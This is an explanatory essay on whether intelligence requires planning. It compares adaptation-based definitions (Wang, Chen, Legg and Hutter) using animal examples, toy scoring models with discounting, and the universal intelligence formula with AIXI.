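# Does Intelligence Require Planning? Adaptation, Anticipation and Behavioural Tests

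## What do intelligence, adaptation, anticipation and planning mean here?

Psychologists, biologists, philosophers and computer scientists have never agreed on what intelligence is. Many describe it as adaptation, meaning that an agent (a person, an animal, a machine or anything else that acts toward goals) is intelligent to the extent that it fits its behaviour to its environment. Some critics reply that this leaves out planning for the future, which seems to be a large part of what makes people clever. The dispute is over whether an agent has to plan to count as intelligent.

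Wild red squirrels in North America gather white spruce cones into a central store and defend the territory around it. *Seasonal, spatial, and maternal effects on gut microbiome in wild red squirrels* describes a population in which juveniles that fail to get a territory before their first winter generally die, and only about 26% of offspring reach the age of one. In October, a young squirrel has stored its cones but has never been through a winter. By spring, we can check whether the cones kept it alive. Should a definition of intelligence count its behaviour as at all intelligent before then?

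A squirrel's store suits the coming winter, and an observer who knows the local climate can say so in October. Whether the squirrel has any idea of the coming winter is a separate question. Suddendorf, Redshaw and Bulley, in *Instinct vs. Insight*, an excerpt from their 2022 book on foresight, think it has none. Even a young squirrel with no experience of winter collects food, so they conclude that instinct must be driving it. In a conversation reported by Chedd (2009) in *Squirrels Bury Nuts, But Are They Planning Ahead?*, the Harvard psychologist Dan Gilbert suggested that as the days shorten, less light reaches the squirrel's eye, which triggers its "nut burying program". He wasn't presenting an experiment and may be wrong about the trigger. The argument from the first winter holds either way, because a squirrel that has never lived through a winter has very little on which to base a forecast.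 The argument is weaker for older squirrels, which might remember last year, but if instinct is enough to fill the first store, memory isn't needed to explain later ones.

### What existing definitions mention

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71 informal definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and professional groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The World Book Encyclopedia defines intelligence as "the ability to adapt to the environment", and the psychologist J. P. Das defines it as "the ability to plan and structure one's behavior with an end in view". Others mention neither adaptation nor planning, such as Edwin Boring's remark that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure.

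Words for planning are rare in the collection. Only three of the 71 entries contain any form of "plan", and none contains "foresight", "future", "anticipate" or "predict". Some form of "adapt" appears in 14, or 18 if "adjust" counts as well. No entry has both "plan" and "adapt", so 54 have neither. These counts include an entry only if the word itself, or a form of it, is in the text.

The three entries that use the word "plan" come from Das, Wikipedia (as of October 2006) and *Mainstream Science on Intelligence* (1997), a statement signed by 52 experts and published by Linda Gottfredson. The statement describes a general mental capability that involves, "among other things", the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience. Wikipedia's wording is so similar that the two hardly count as independent sources.

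Counting words can mislead, though. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone wrote of holding back an instinctive response and revising it in the light of "imaginally experienced trial and error". Trying things out in imagination before doing them amounts to planning, but the strict rule misses it. A bigger problem with treating the other 68 entries as evidence against planning is that a definition can imply an ability without mentioning it. In their own one-sentence summary of the collection, which they have also turned into a formula, Legg and Hutter equate intelligence with how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments. They leave out learning and adaptation because they consider both implicit, since an agent needs them to succeed in many environments. By the same reasoning, planning is implicit too, provided that it helps agents succeed.

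More recent proposals split in a similar way. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult, and they score systems on ten equally weighted areas of ability. Planning is one of five abilities within the area of reasoning. Adaptation is another, but it covers only working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on right and wrong answers. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) put adaptation at the centre and would measure it by how fast a system learns new tasks. They treat planning as a means of adapting and recommend world models as a useful mechanism for planning. A world model is information that can be used to predict an agent's next situation from its present situation and action.

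In this report, "adaptation" means a change in an agent's own behaviour that helps it better meet its goals in its environment. The AI researcher Pei Wang uses the word more widely, to include reshaping the environment to suit the agent. The word can also refer to a puzzle with a hidden rule or to nearly the whole of intelligence. In biology, it can mean a trait that natural selection has favoured, where the change happens in a lineage over generations.

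This definition doesn't specify when the improvement has to appear. The squirrel that switches to hoarding in October may be no better off until February. The horizon is how far ahead outcomes count, either in an agent's choice or in the score somebody gives the agent. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) objects that adaptation-based definitions overemphasise reactions to the present environment, which is essentially an objection to a short horizon.

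### Four levels of behaviour

A walker's responses to rain can show the differences. When a raindrop hits the walker's eye, the walker blinks. This is a fixed reaction, in which a given input triggers a given act, regardless of what the act led to last time.

A walker who gets wet and then steps under an awning shows correction after feedback. The agent acts, detects the result and changes what it does, so at least a little of the bad outcome has to happen first. A thermostat works this way when it turns on the heating in a room that has already gone cold.

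On another day the sky darkens, and the walker picks up an umbrella out of habit, without deliberating, and stays dry. This is anticipation from a cue. The link between cue and response can come from evolution or from learning. Suddendorf and colleagues mention that chickens often look up when a shadow moves across the ground, apparently to check for a hawk. As an example of a learned link, Suddendorf and Corballis (2007), in *The evolution of foresight*, describe an animal that salivates at a sound because food has followed that sound before. They call such behaviour "stimulus-bound". The animal can learn new signals, but it responds only when a signal is present.

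Planning is choosing an action by comparing the predicted outcomes of several possible actions. The walker reads at noon that rain will start at five, and compares leaving at four with work unfinished, leaving at six and getting soaked, and staying until eight and missing dinner. Planning requires at least two options, a predicted outcome for each, and a choice that depends on those predictions. It still counts as planning if the forecast is wrong or the plan is bad.

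An agent at any of the first three levels is a reactive agent, which acts on present or past inputs without comparing predicted outcomes. "Anticipation" is a broader word that covers any act that suits a later condition, whatever the mechanism, so a planner anticipates, and so do a squirrel acting on instinct and even a bacterium. *E. coli* switches on its genes for digesting maltose while it is still in the lactose-rich part of the gut, a couple of hours before it reaches the maltose. Suddendorf and colleagues explain that the cell needs no forecast to do this, because the sugars always come in that order and the strains that happened to switch at the right time out-reproduced the others.

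So the squirrel in October already counts as anticipating, since its behaviour suits the coming winter, but that does not yet show that it plans.

The definition of planning used here also doesn't require imagining the future, though many people associate the two. Suddendorf and Corballis are mostly interested in what they call mental time travel, the capacity to imagine a particular future event as if living through it, such as a job interview and its likely questions. This is one way to predict an outcome, and it is demanding. A chess program predicts where a move leads, presumably without imagining anything, so it plans under this definition.

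The four levels are hard to tell apart in practice because they can produce the same act. A walker may carry an umbrella out of habit or after comparing outcomes, and a single observation will not show which, though several might. If the walker's whole route today runs through a covered arcade, someone acting from habit will probably still take the umbrella when the sky is dark, while a planner will probably leave it at home.

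When an egg rolls away from the nest, a greylag goose stretches out her neck and rolls it back with the underside of her bill. If an experimenter takes the egg away halfway through, she finishes the movement anyway. Konrad Lorenz and Nikolaas Tinbergen found that she would roll even a cube-shaped toy. These tests showed from her behaviour alone that the reaction was fixed, although it looks like foresight.

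### Judging by behaviour alone

The goose experiments rely on observing what the bird does. A behavioural criterion generalises this approach into a rule for ascribing intelligence based on what an agent does, regardless of its inner workings.

Such a rule is attractive mainly because it can apply to very different agents. The engineer James Albus wanted one definition to cover intelligence "from that of an insect to that of an Einstein", and from that of a thermostat to that of the most sophisticated computer anyone could build. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes Albus with approval and adds the practical reason that people mostly care whether an AI performs well enough to do a job, and much less whether it has a particular internal feature.

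In *Intelligent Behaviour*, the philosopher Coelho Mollo (2022) argues that a notion of intelligence that several sciences can share should not favour in advance one species, living things over artificial ones, or one kind of mechanism. If language or chess is the standard, an animal with a very different body and different needs fails before anyone has studied it. Coelho Mollo therefore looks for behaviour that is, "often enough", general (appropriate in a variety of circumstances), flexible (changing suitably when circumstances are new or uncertain), goal-directed, and adaptive (changing suitably in the light of the agent's past dealings with the world).

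None of these features refers to the future, and the last refers to the past. The young squirrel's hoarding plausibly serves a goal, but it doesn't depend on experience of past winters, and the squirrel would need to show a much wider range of behaviour for the other features to apply. Planning is not enough for intelligence on this account either. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, picked its moves by comparing where they would lead. Coelho Mollo cites it as a system that chooses rationally within one narrow domain but is not intelligent, because it can do nothing else.

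A well-known objection to judging intelligence by behaviour comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who imagined a machine that looks up a sensible response to every possible input in a gigantic table. Its behaviour would match a person's, but Block thought it plainly would have no intelligence. Coelho Mollo replies that the laws of nature rule out such a machine, and that the four features were never meant as a strict definition. They are more like a list of symptoms, which can fail on a bizarre case and still be useful for real animals and computers. This seems right, but it means accepting that judgements based on symptoms will sometimes be wrong.

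Others think a purely behavioural rule is incomplete. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) agrees that a definition should cover organisms, machines and collectives, and should permit measurement. But it criticises existing definitions, including Legg and Hutter's, for being largely neutral about an agent's internal workings. It argues that a full account would specify which internal differences matter once the use of energy, time and memory is considered. This is relevant to planning because saying that an agent plans is a claim about how it chooses, and a behavioural criterion can credit planning only where it affects what the agent does.

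### Three readings of "must"

"Intelligence must include planning" can be a claim about the meaning of a word, like "bachelors must be unmarried". No experiment could confirm or refute such a claim. The relevant evidence is how careful speakers use the word, and one clear case of an agent that they call intelligent although it cannot plan would refute it. Legg and Hutter's collection of definitions counts against the claim a little, even allowing for what the definitions leave implicit. So does the scoring scheme of Hendrycks and colleagues. A full score requires planning, but a system that cannot plan would lose at most a tenth of the total for that reason. Coelho Mollo doubts that interesting scientific concepts have strict definitions. If that is correct, adaptation is not part of the meaning of "intelligence" either.

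Someone can give up the claim about meaning and still hold that agents need planning to succeed across many situations. This is a claim about the world, and we can test it mathematically or by comparing agents that plan with agents that do not. *Wild Orangutan Males Plan and Communicate Their Travel Direction* says in its introduction that most animals probably manage well without planning, because innate rules and learned associations are often good enough and the larger brain that planning requires uses extra calories. This energy use matters on MIRI's working definition, which divides an agent's power to get what it wants by the resources it uses. A planner that did no better than an agent that relied on habit, but burned more energy, would be less intelligent by that definition.

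But the claim depends heavily on the words "many situations". Suddendorf and Corballis note that instinctive hoarding serves an animal well while the seasons keep to their pattern, but puts it at a disadvantage when they change. One squirrel thriving in one stable forest is therefore weak evidence against the claim. To refute it, we would need an agent that copes without planning in a great many different places, including some that neither it nor its ancestors have encountered.

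The most modest reading is that planning is a useful sign of intelligence, as fever is of infection, even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Assessing this reading means measuring how often planning turns up in agents that are otherwise unintelligent, as it did in Deep Blue, and how often intelligent agents fail to show it. Chen already treats adaptation as a result of intelligence from which an observer can infer intelligence, and denies that it is the definition. Planning could be treated the same way, which would give test designers good reason to look for it even if the definition of intelligence didn't mention it.

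## Why might a definition based on adaptation undervalue planning?

Chen's objection takes up one paragraph of a paper about fifty pages long. The paper reviews six kinds of definition, and adaptation comes fourth. Chen grants that experts agree on it more than on most others, and that it leaves room for many sorts of beings to count as intelligent. The trouble is supposed to be that it can't account for planning, which most people regard as part of intelligence. Step by step, the argument runs:

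1. Adaptation is always adaptation to an environment, and that environment is already in place.
2. On a definition of this kind, an agent succeeds to the extent that it adapts well to that environment. How it represents or anticipates the future inside makes no difference.
3. So the definition gives credit for responses to present pressures, and little or none for anticipating changes that may come.
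4. Planning for the future is part of what people mean by intelligence.
5. So the definition undervalues part of intelligence.

Step 3 doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2, because an environment that already exists also has a future. The squirrel in the October forest will still need to live there in February, so anyone who judges how well it fits the forest over a full year will give it credit for the cones. To reach step 3, Chen must also assume that the evaluator uses a present-moment score, which credits only the results an agent gets at the time somebody observes it.

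Chen comes close to supplying this premise a little later, by saying that a living thing's act is a successful adaptation if it brings the animal into a state better for survival or reproduction than the previous one. If "previous" means the moment before, a squirrel hoarding food in October fails the test, because it ends the day tired and no better fed. But in the same paragraph Chen gives bird migration as an example of successful adaptation, and a migrating bird is presumably worse off for much of the journey. So Chen doesn't stick to the strict reading, and without it the argument lacks a premise it needs.

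### Carnap's four requirements

Chen judges definitions based on adaptation by a standard from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and doesn't claim that they are false. Around 1950, Carnap wanted an exact definition of probability and found the existing proposals in disarray. He called replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one that scientists can use "explication". In his view, a replacement can't be right or wrong, only more or less satisfactory, and he set four requirements for it.

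The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. Chen gives the example of defining intelligence as the time somebody needs to run 100 metres, which would fail this requirement even if the time were measured precisely. The new concept should also be exact. A dictionary definition of intelligence in terms of "understanding" is not, because nobody has defined understanding exactly either. The concept should be fruitful, meaning that it helps scientists state general laws, as temperature does. Chen checks for this by asking whether it is practical for researchers to test the definition, and whether an agent that does better in the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. Simplicity matters least, and Carnap would use it mainly to choose between concepts that meet the other requirements about equally well.

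The objection about planning concerns similarity, but Carnap wrote that "close similarity is not required." He gave the example of fish, a word people once used for more or less anything that lived in the sea, including whales and seals. Zoologists replaced this concept with a narrower, more useful one. A defender of adaptation could say that science can likewise drop planning from the everyday concept of intelligence. I doubt many would find this convincing, because zoologists had discovered many differences between whales and fish, and nobody has made a comparable discovery separating planning from the rest of intelligence.

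Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, had already applied the same four requirements and reached the opposite conclusion, favouring adaptation. Wang points out that the requirements conflict and that each researcher decides how much weight to give them. Wang and Chen also start from different everyday ideas, since Wang wants to capture what separates a mind from an ordinary computer program and Chen wants a scale for comparing people with AI systems. Carnap similarly found that people who seemed to disagree about probability were often defining two different things, the degree to which evidence supports a claim and an event's long-run frequency.

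### Three complaints in one argument

Chen objects that a score based on adaptation covers only the present, takes the environment as fixed, and ignores what goes on inside the agent. An agricultural college could make the same mistakes in ranking farmers. If it weighed only this year's harvest, it would ignore what each farmer had done to next year's soil. If it tested them all on plots with the same weather every year, the results would not show how they would cope with a drought. And if it recorded yields without asking why a farmer left one field fallow, a lucky farmer could score as well as a careful one.

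Fixing one of these problems doesn't necessarily fix the others. A twenty-year record of harvests in good and bad weather would address the focus on the present and the assumption of a fixed environment, but it wouldn't show the college who foresaw the droughts. Interviews would help with that, even if the college still weighed only this year's wheat.

Testing an agent in many places doesn't solve the problem of a fixed environment either. To show how adaptation could apply to machines, Chen imagines a person and an AI system that both learn to recognise faces in Japan and then do so in the United States, the Netherlands and Kenya. In this example, what they learned carries over to new places, but each country is a separate test, and nothing in any of them changes in a way that the person or the system could have prepared for.

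Calling an environment "fixed" can also mean two things, that its laws never change or that its situation never changes. Wang makes this sort of complaint about AIXI, an idealised agent associated with Legg and Hutter's formula, saying that its actions can change its rewards "but cannot change the environment". That seems too strong. The rules of chess never change, but every move changes the position, so a player has reason to think ahead. A definition can therefore credit foresight when the laws are fixed, but not when the situation never changes, because then there is nothing to foresee.

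Chen recognises that the complaint about inner processes is the hardest to act on. One repair would be to count only adaptations that come from an agent's own beliefs and desires. Chen rejects this because, although it would bring the definition closer to the everyday idea of intelligence, it would also make the definition less exact and harder to test.

Chen's discussion of rewards runs into the same difficulty. In the marshmallow experiment, a child can eat a marshmallow now or wait and get more. If the experimenter scores only the final number of marshmallows, a child who waited gets a high score whether the child foresaw the result or just happened to make the better choice. Chen therefore thinks measuring after every action gives better evidence that the subject's choices caused the result, and compares this to trusting an investment adviser with steady returns over one with a few spectacular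 years. The worry is reasonable, but it supports using short horizons, which Chen objects to in definitions based on adaptation.

### How much of the charge does Wang's definition answer?

Wang's definition is the obvious one to test because it came first when Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis surveyed researchers and engineers on nine definitions of intelligence. Chen gives the share who agreed or strongly agreed with it as 56%, while the introduction to a 2020 journal issue about the definition gives 58.6% of 567 respondents.

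Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with "insufficient knowledge and resources". The system has limited memory and processing power, and it works in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if late. It is also open, with no limit on what it may learn or have to do, even if this conflicts with what it already believes.

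Adaptation, in Wang's sense, is the mechanism by which such a system uses "its past experience to predict the future situations" and allocates limited resources among unlimited demands. The definition already includes prediction, and Chen's first two premises don't fit it either, for reasons that appear in Chen's own summary of it, a page before the objection. Wang counts changing the environment to suit the agent as adaptation, so the agent doesn't have to accept its environment as it is. Wang also treats adaptation as a matter of effort more than outcome, so success isn't the criterion.

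Wang judges an adjustment strictly by the experience the system had when it made it. Suppose a family moves to higher ground after three floods, and then a ten-year drought begins. The move was expensive and did no good, so it wouldn't count as adaptation in the sense used in this report, which requires an improvement. It would count for Wang. His standard suits planning rather well, since people also have to make plans before they know how things will turn out.

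Still, a system can predict the future without planning. A walker who takes an umbrella out of habit when the sky darkens is using past experience to prepare for rain, and Wang's definition covers this behaviour as well as that of a walker who compares leaving at four with leaving at six. Wang does expect planning to appear, and in NARS, the reasoning system that Wang designed around the definition, planning, learning and searching are aspects of one process. But another system might satisfy the definition without ever comparing outcomes.

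It is also somewhat unclear what the experts in the survey were agreeing to. Wang describes adaptation as prediction in the explanation of the definition, but not in the one-sentence definition itself, which Legg and Hutter include in their collection. Someone who agreed with the sentence alone could have had in mind the narrow idea that Chen attacks. Others have clearly read the definition as Wang intended. For example, *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) quotes the explanation with approval and prefers it to other uses of "adapt".

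Thórisson (2020), in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*, calls Wang's definition of intelligence the most important so far but finds the word "adaptation" too loose, since even sand "adapts" to the shape of a bucket. Species adapt by producing variations and keeping what works, whereas thought, according to Thórisson, works by reasoning with models built from experience. An agent uses these models to predict and explain things and to achieve its goals.

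Thórisson's remedy is to require that the agent, or somebody else, can place arbitrary constraints on the adaptation, such as doing the dishes without breaking them, or doing them before noon. In one example the agent does look ahead, setting itself a noon deadline for marking student assignments because this "frees up the afternoon for paper writing". But an agent that merely obeyed somebody else's deadline would also be adapting under a constraint, so the new wording doesn't require planning.

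### What credit does preparing for predictable change earn?

Wang contrasts intelligent systems with "instinctive" ones, which always give the same solution to the same problem. Ordinary computer programs and many simple animals are instinctive in this sense. In *Intelligence as adaptation*, a section of an online book on intelligence, Wang concedes that instinct often does better. If an environment never changes, or changes predictably, such as in a cycle, a fixed system is more stable and efficient, and flexibility can only make things worse. Intelligence has the advantage when changes are unpredictable but not too fast or radical.

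Wang's definition may undervalue planning if handling predictable changes doesn't count as intelligence, because those are the changes an agent can best prepare for. A squirrel's instinctive hoarding for winter doesn't count, which seems fair. But it would be odd if an agent's working out in October what it would need in February didn't count either, simply because winter comes every year.

The difficulty eases because a change can be predictable without ever having happened before. Suppose a city announces that a bridge will close on Thursday. Everyone who hears the news can predict the closure with near certainty, but commuters have neither an evolved response to it nor a habit for dealing with it. Fixed rules work well for recurring changes, such as winter, but are of little use here. A commuter who compares the ferry with the long way round can be ready by Wednesday night.

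Wang's definition can give the commuter some credit for using the news, because an open system has to take in new information and act on it. But a commuter who has learned to leave an hour early whenever the radio mentions roadworks would get the same credit without comparing any routes.

Measurement raises a further problem. In *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, Wang (2022) defines skill, S(t), as how well a system solves problems at time t, and identifies intelligence with S′(t), the rate at which skill is changing. For a conventional program, S(t) is constant, so S′(t) is zero. In machine learning as researchers usually practise it, S(t) rises during training and then levels off, so S′(t) falls towards zero. In the kind of adaptive system Wang wants to build, S(t) keeps rising and S′(t) stays roughly constant.

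IQ was originally a measure of how fast children learned. A ten-year-old with an IQ of 120 had the knowledge of a typical twelve-year-old, and since babies start out with similar abilities, that meant the child had learned faster. The same inference doesn't work for computers, because they can start with almost any level of skill.

The complaint about scoring only the present doesn't apply to Wang's definition, at least in its simplest form, because a single score, however high, doesn't reveal S′(t), the rate at which capability improves. But a rate of improvement isn't a measure of foresight. A chess program that looks ten moves ahead and never learns anything has an S′(t) of zero, however good its plans are. And if S(t) records results such as income, a student who gives up paid work to train as a nurse will seem to be getting less intelligent for three years, whereas S(t) will rise throughout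 if it records what the student could do when tested. Wang means something like what the student could do, since S(t) stands for capability, but an evaluator who has only the results to go on could easily measure those instead.

### Choosing environments and coping with change

The psychologist Robert Sternberg deals with the fixed environment more directly. His account of intelligence includes shaping an environment and selecting a different one, as well as adapting to the current one, so Chen's first premise doesn't apply to it. For example, someone deciding whether to leave a town whose factory is about to close has to consider places where they have never lived, often by comparing how life would go in each.

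Selecting an environment doesn't always take planning. Woodlice move more in dry air and slow down in damp air, so they tend to collect in damp places, even though each one responds only to the air around it. If we judge them by where they end up, they have selected a good environment. A definition of intelligence that includes selecting environments can therefore credit a reactive agent as much as a planner.

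The objection applies more strongly to Coelho Mollo's four features of intelligent behaviour (generality, flexibility, goal-directedness and adaptiveness), because none of them refers to the future. The commuter who books a ferry on Wednesday is pursuing a goal, and is probably being flexible too, because the situation is unusual. But someone who discovers on Thursday morning that the bridge is closed and finds another way across can show the same features.

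Planners would not necessarily do badly on this account. Planning may well help an agent behave flexibly across a range of situations, and it would then count indirectly. Chen's third complaint applies to the account only in the way it applies to every behavioural criterion. A stronger version of the objection would be that the list could have included a behavioural sign of foresight but doesn't, such as preparing for a change before there is any evidence of it.

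### Why being too broad is a different problem

Before raising the objection about planning, Chen repeats one from Gignac and Szodorai (2024), that if adapting well is enough for intelligence, then bacteria are intelligent. Chen adds the examples of viruses that can infect several host species, tardigrades that survive freezing and high pressure, and jumping spiders that vary their movements to suit their prey. Gignac and Szodorai also mention migrating birds, whose journeys are a successful adaptation but partly instinctive.

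Both objections conclude that adaptation is the wrong basis for a definition, but this objection is about agents that get too much credit, while the one about planning is about agents that get too little. A change that answers one objection may leave the other untouched or make it stronger. Wang requires an individual to change within its own lifetime because of its own experience. This rules out the tardigrade's toughness and the inherited gene-switching of *E. coli*, but adds no credit for planning. Counting results over a whole year would give planners more credit, but it would do the same for the squirrel and the birds.

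Requiring planning would deal with both objections, but it would also exclude any agent that learns quickly and copes with a great many situations without comparing outcomes. Whether such agents exist is an empirical question that a definition shouldn't settle.

The birds are also a problem for Chen's own argument. Many of them leave before the food runs out, so migration clearly suits a later condition. If a definition based on adaptation gives migration too much credit, it gives credit for preparing for the future. Chen can still fairly complain that it does so regardless of how the birds prepare. But that is the complaint about inner processes, and it doesn't support the claim that such definitions reward only reactions to the present.

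### Which definitions does the argument hit?

The argument works best against the shortest definitions. World Book's "the ability to adapt to the environment" doesn't specify when the benefits have to appear, whether the environment changes or whether it matters how the agent adapts. Readers can fill in these details as Chen does, but they can equally assume a long horizon and a changing world, so the definition is more vague than biased toward the present.

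The AI researcher Roger Schank's version, "Intelligence means getting better over time", can't be applied at a single moment. Like Wang's rate of improvement, it also doesn't count plans that were good from the beginning as a sign of intelligence. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments, with limited resources and "according to certain principles". Xu deliberately leaves the controversial part to the principles, so anyone who thinks planning is essential could add it there, but the definition itself doesn't include it.

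Most of the argument does not apply to *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, which defines intelligence as an adaptive system's capacity to build up and use internal structure that improves "prediction, control, and robustness" across a range of environments, within limits on energy, time and memory. This definition includes both the future and the agent's internal workings. But the structure can be evolved or learned, implicit or explicit, so an inherited tendency to store cones could qualify. Like Wang's definition, it takes the future into account but gives planning no higher status than simpler kinds of anticipation.

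The wording of Legg and Hutter's goal-based definition gives no extra weight to the present. Whether the argument applies to it depends on how far ahead the goals lie and how long the evaluator keeps measuring results.

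## When does scoring present performance rank agents wrongly?

Suppose a year has ten periods, seven mild and then three harsh. In a mild period, an agent can either feed, which earns 3 points, or store food, which earns 1 point immediately and 3 points in one later harsh period. An agent without stored food earns nothing in a harsh period. A reactive agent that always feeds earns 21 points. A planner anticipates the harsh periods, feeds for four periods, stores food in periods 5 to 7, and earns 24.

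| Total after period | Feeder | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | 13 |
| 6 | 18 | 14 |
| 7 | 21 | 15 |
| 8 | 21 | 18 |
| 9 | 21 | 21 |
| 10 | 21 | 24 |

An evaluator who stops counting after period 7 will find the planner trailing 15 to 21. The agents tie at 21 after period 9, and the planner leads only after period 10, with 24 to 21. So the evaluator would rank the agents correctly at only one of the ten possible stopping points.

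A present-moment score favours the feeder in periods 5 to 7, by 3 points to 1 in each period, and the planner in periods 8 to 10, by 3 to 0. If the evaluator picks a period at random, the feeder can expect 2.1 points and the planner 2.4, which is the right order. The ranking is wrong when the evaluator looks only at periods in which the planner scores less because it is preparing. Looking only at winter would exaggerate the planner's lead, giving a total of 9 to 0 when its lead over the year is 3 points.

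Each time an agent stores instead of feeding, it gives up 2 points and later gains 3. There are only three harsh periods, so a fourth store would be wasted and the total would fall to 22. An agent that stored in all seven mild periods would finish with 16, well behind the feeder. Scoring over a longer period therefore favours preparation only if it gains more points than it gives up before the scoring ends.

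### Doubt and delay

The planner was certain that winter would come and valued a meal in February as much as one in October. Real agents are usually somewhat doubtful and impatient. Let p be the chance of winter, and let g be the value now of a point that arrives one period later. A point that arrives k periods later is then worth g to the power k. Lowering the value of later rewards in this way is called discounting.

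Feeding is worth 3, and storing is worth 1 + 3 × p × gᵏ, so storing is better only if p × gᵏ is greater than 2/3. Without discounting, this means the probability of winter must be above 2/3. If winter is certain and g is 0.9, storing beats feeding with a delay of three periods (0.729) but not four (0.656). Delay also raises the probability of winter needed to justify storing. With g at 0.9 and a delay of three periods, the agent should store only if it is more than about 91% sure of winter.

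In the example, all three stores pass because each waits three periods if the agent eats its oldest food first. However, the agent does best by feeding in period 5 and storing only in periods 6 and 7. It then goes hungry in period 10, but because that is five periods later, it weights the loss at only 0.59 (0.9 to the fifth power). It finishes with 23 points. An observer who expected a perfect planner to reach 24 might call this poor planning, although the agent just cared less about period 10.

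An evaluator can also discount, watching the whole year but multiplying the value of points by 0.85 for each period of delay. The planner with three stores then ranks below the feeder, because points delayed by three periods keep only 61% of their value. The discount is fair if an animal has a 15% chance of dying in each period, since a later meal is then worth less to it. If the evaluator is merely impatient, discounting is the same error as stopping early.

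Even a score that runs for long enough can mislead if it comes from a single trial. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, imagine a questioner who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who answers yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any sensible player will keep saying yes, but in the thirteenth round the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter therefore, like Wang, judge a choice by what the agent knew at the time, so storing food for a very likely winter is a good choice even if the winter never comes.

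### Preparation without planning

Another agent, the hoarder, has an inborn rule to store food when the days reach a certain length, which in this world happens in periods 5 to 7. It never compares outcomes, so it is reactive, like the feeder. Yet it matches the planner in every period and also gets 24 points. Scoring the whole year ranks the planner and the hoarder correctly against the feeder, but it can't show which of the two planned.

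An agent that tosses a coin in each mild period to decide whether to store can reach the same total by chance, because storing in any three mild periods gives 24 points. It will do so in about 27% of years, and its average of 22.1 is still better than the feeder's 21. Beating the feeder is therefore weak evidence of foresight, although several years of scores would soon distinguish the coin-tosser from the planner.

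### A score over all environments

One obvious remedy is to test agents in many different worlds. Legg and Hutter's formula for "universal intelligence" does this for every environment that a computer could simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in the set E

- π (pi) is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far.
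- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given what has happened and what the agent has done. The reward is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from the first step onwards without limit.
- E contains all the environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
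- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for more.
- Υ (upsilon) is the agent's overall score.

The formula has no term for planning, but planning can raise an agent's score because V includes later rewards, some of which go only to agents that give something up first. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a small reward or climb for none. If it climbs, it slides down at the next step whatever it does, and receives sixteen times the reward for resting at that step. All rewards halve from one step to the next, which keeps the total within the limit, but climbing and sliding still yields more than five times as much as resting for both steps.

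An agent that tries to maximise only its next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves. An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb, and Legg and Hutter argue that it generally has a higher Υ. But an agent that chose "climb" at every step, without estimating anything, would do just as well on the slide. It would do worse than the forward-looking agent only in other environments, such as those where climbing brings no later reward. Planning therefore raises Υ to the extent that no fixed habit suits all the environments that carry weight.

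AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, plans. It considers every environment in the set that is consistent with its experience, giving simpler ones more weight. It then works out the rewards that each course of action could bring and takes the action with the best expected total. AIXI is a mathematical ideal that no computer could run. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly either, because no program can work out K for every environment.

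### What the formula leaves open

To fit the food-storing year into the formula, we divide all the payoffs by 24, which gives the planner 1 and the feeder 0.875. If describing the year took 100 bits, its weight would be so small that the planner's advantage would add only about 10⁻³¹ to its score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. Foresight therefore raises the score substantially only when it helps in very simple environments, such as the slide. Foresight in choosing a career, which is closer to what most people mean by planning, would add almost nothing.

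Complexity also depends on the reference machine, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An environment with a short description on one machine may have a long one on another. Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that if any reference machine is allowed, then for any behaviour a program could produce, including doing nothing, some machine gives that behaviour a score as close to the maximum as you like. The proof uses an environment that behaves normally while the agent sticks to the chosen behaviour, and gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. A suitable machine gives this environment an enormous weight.

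The feeder could outrank the planner on such a machine. Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural, which seems fair, but they had no general way to identify natural ones.

The same proof implies that a planner with bad enough initial beliefs can do worse than a myopic agent, which pursues only the immediate results of its next action. AIXI also needs a reference machine, which sets its initial beliefs about which environments are likely. A bad one can make AIXI give so much weight to the risk of losing all future reward that it sticks to a poor routine. In Leike and Hutter's example of predicting a sequence of binary digits, AIXI could get only a third of them right, fewer than by guessing at random. With a horizon of a single step it succeeds, because possible losses in the distant future cannot affect its choice. In such a case, a score that ranks the myopic agent higher is correct.

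How to weigh earlier and later rewards is a separate problem. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer catches up at step 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on how much weight the evaluator chooses to give later steps.

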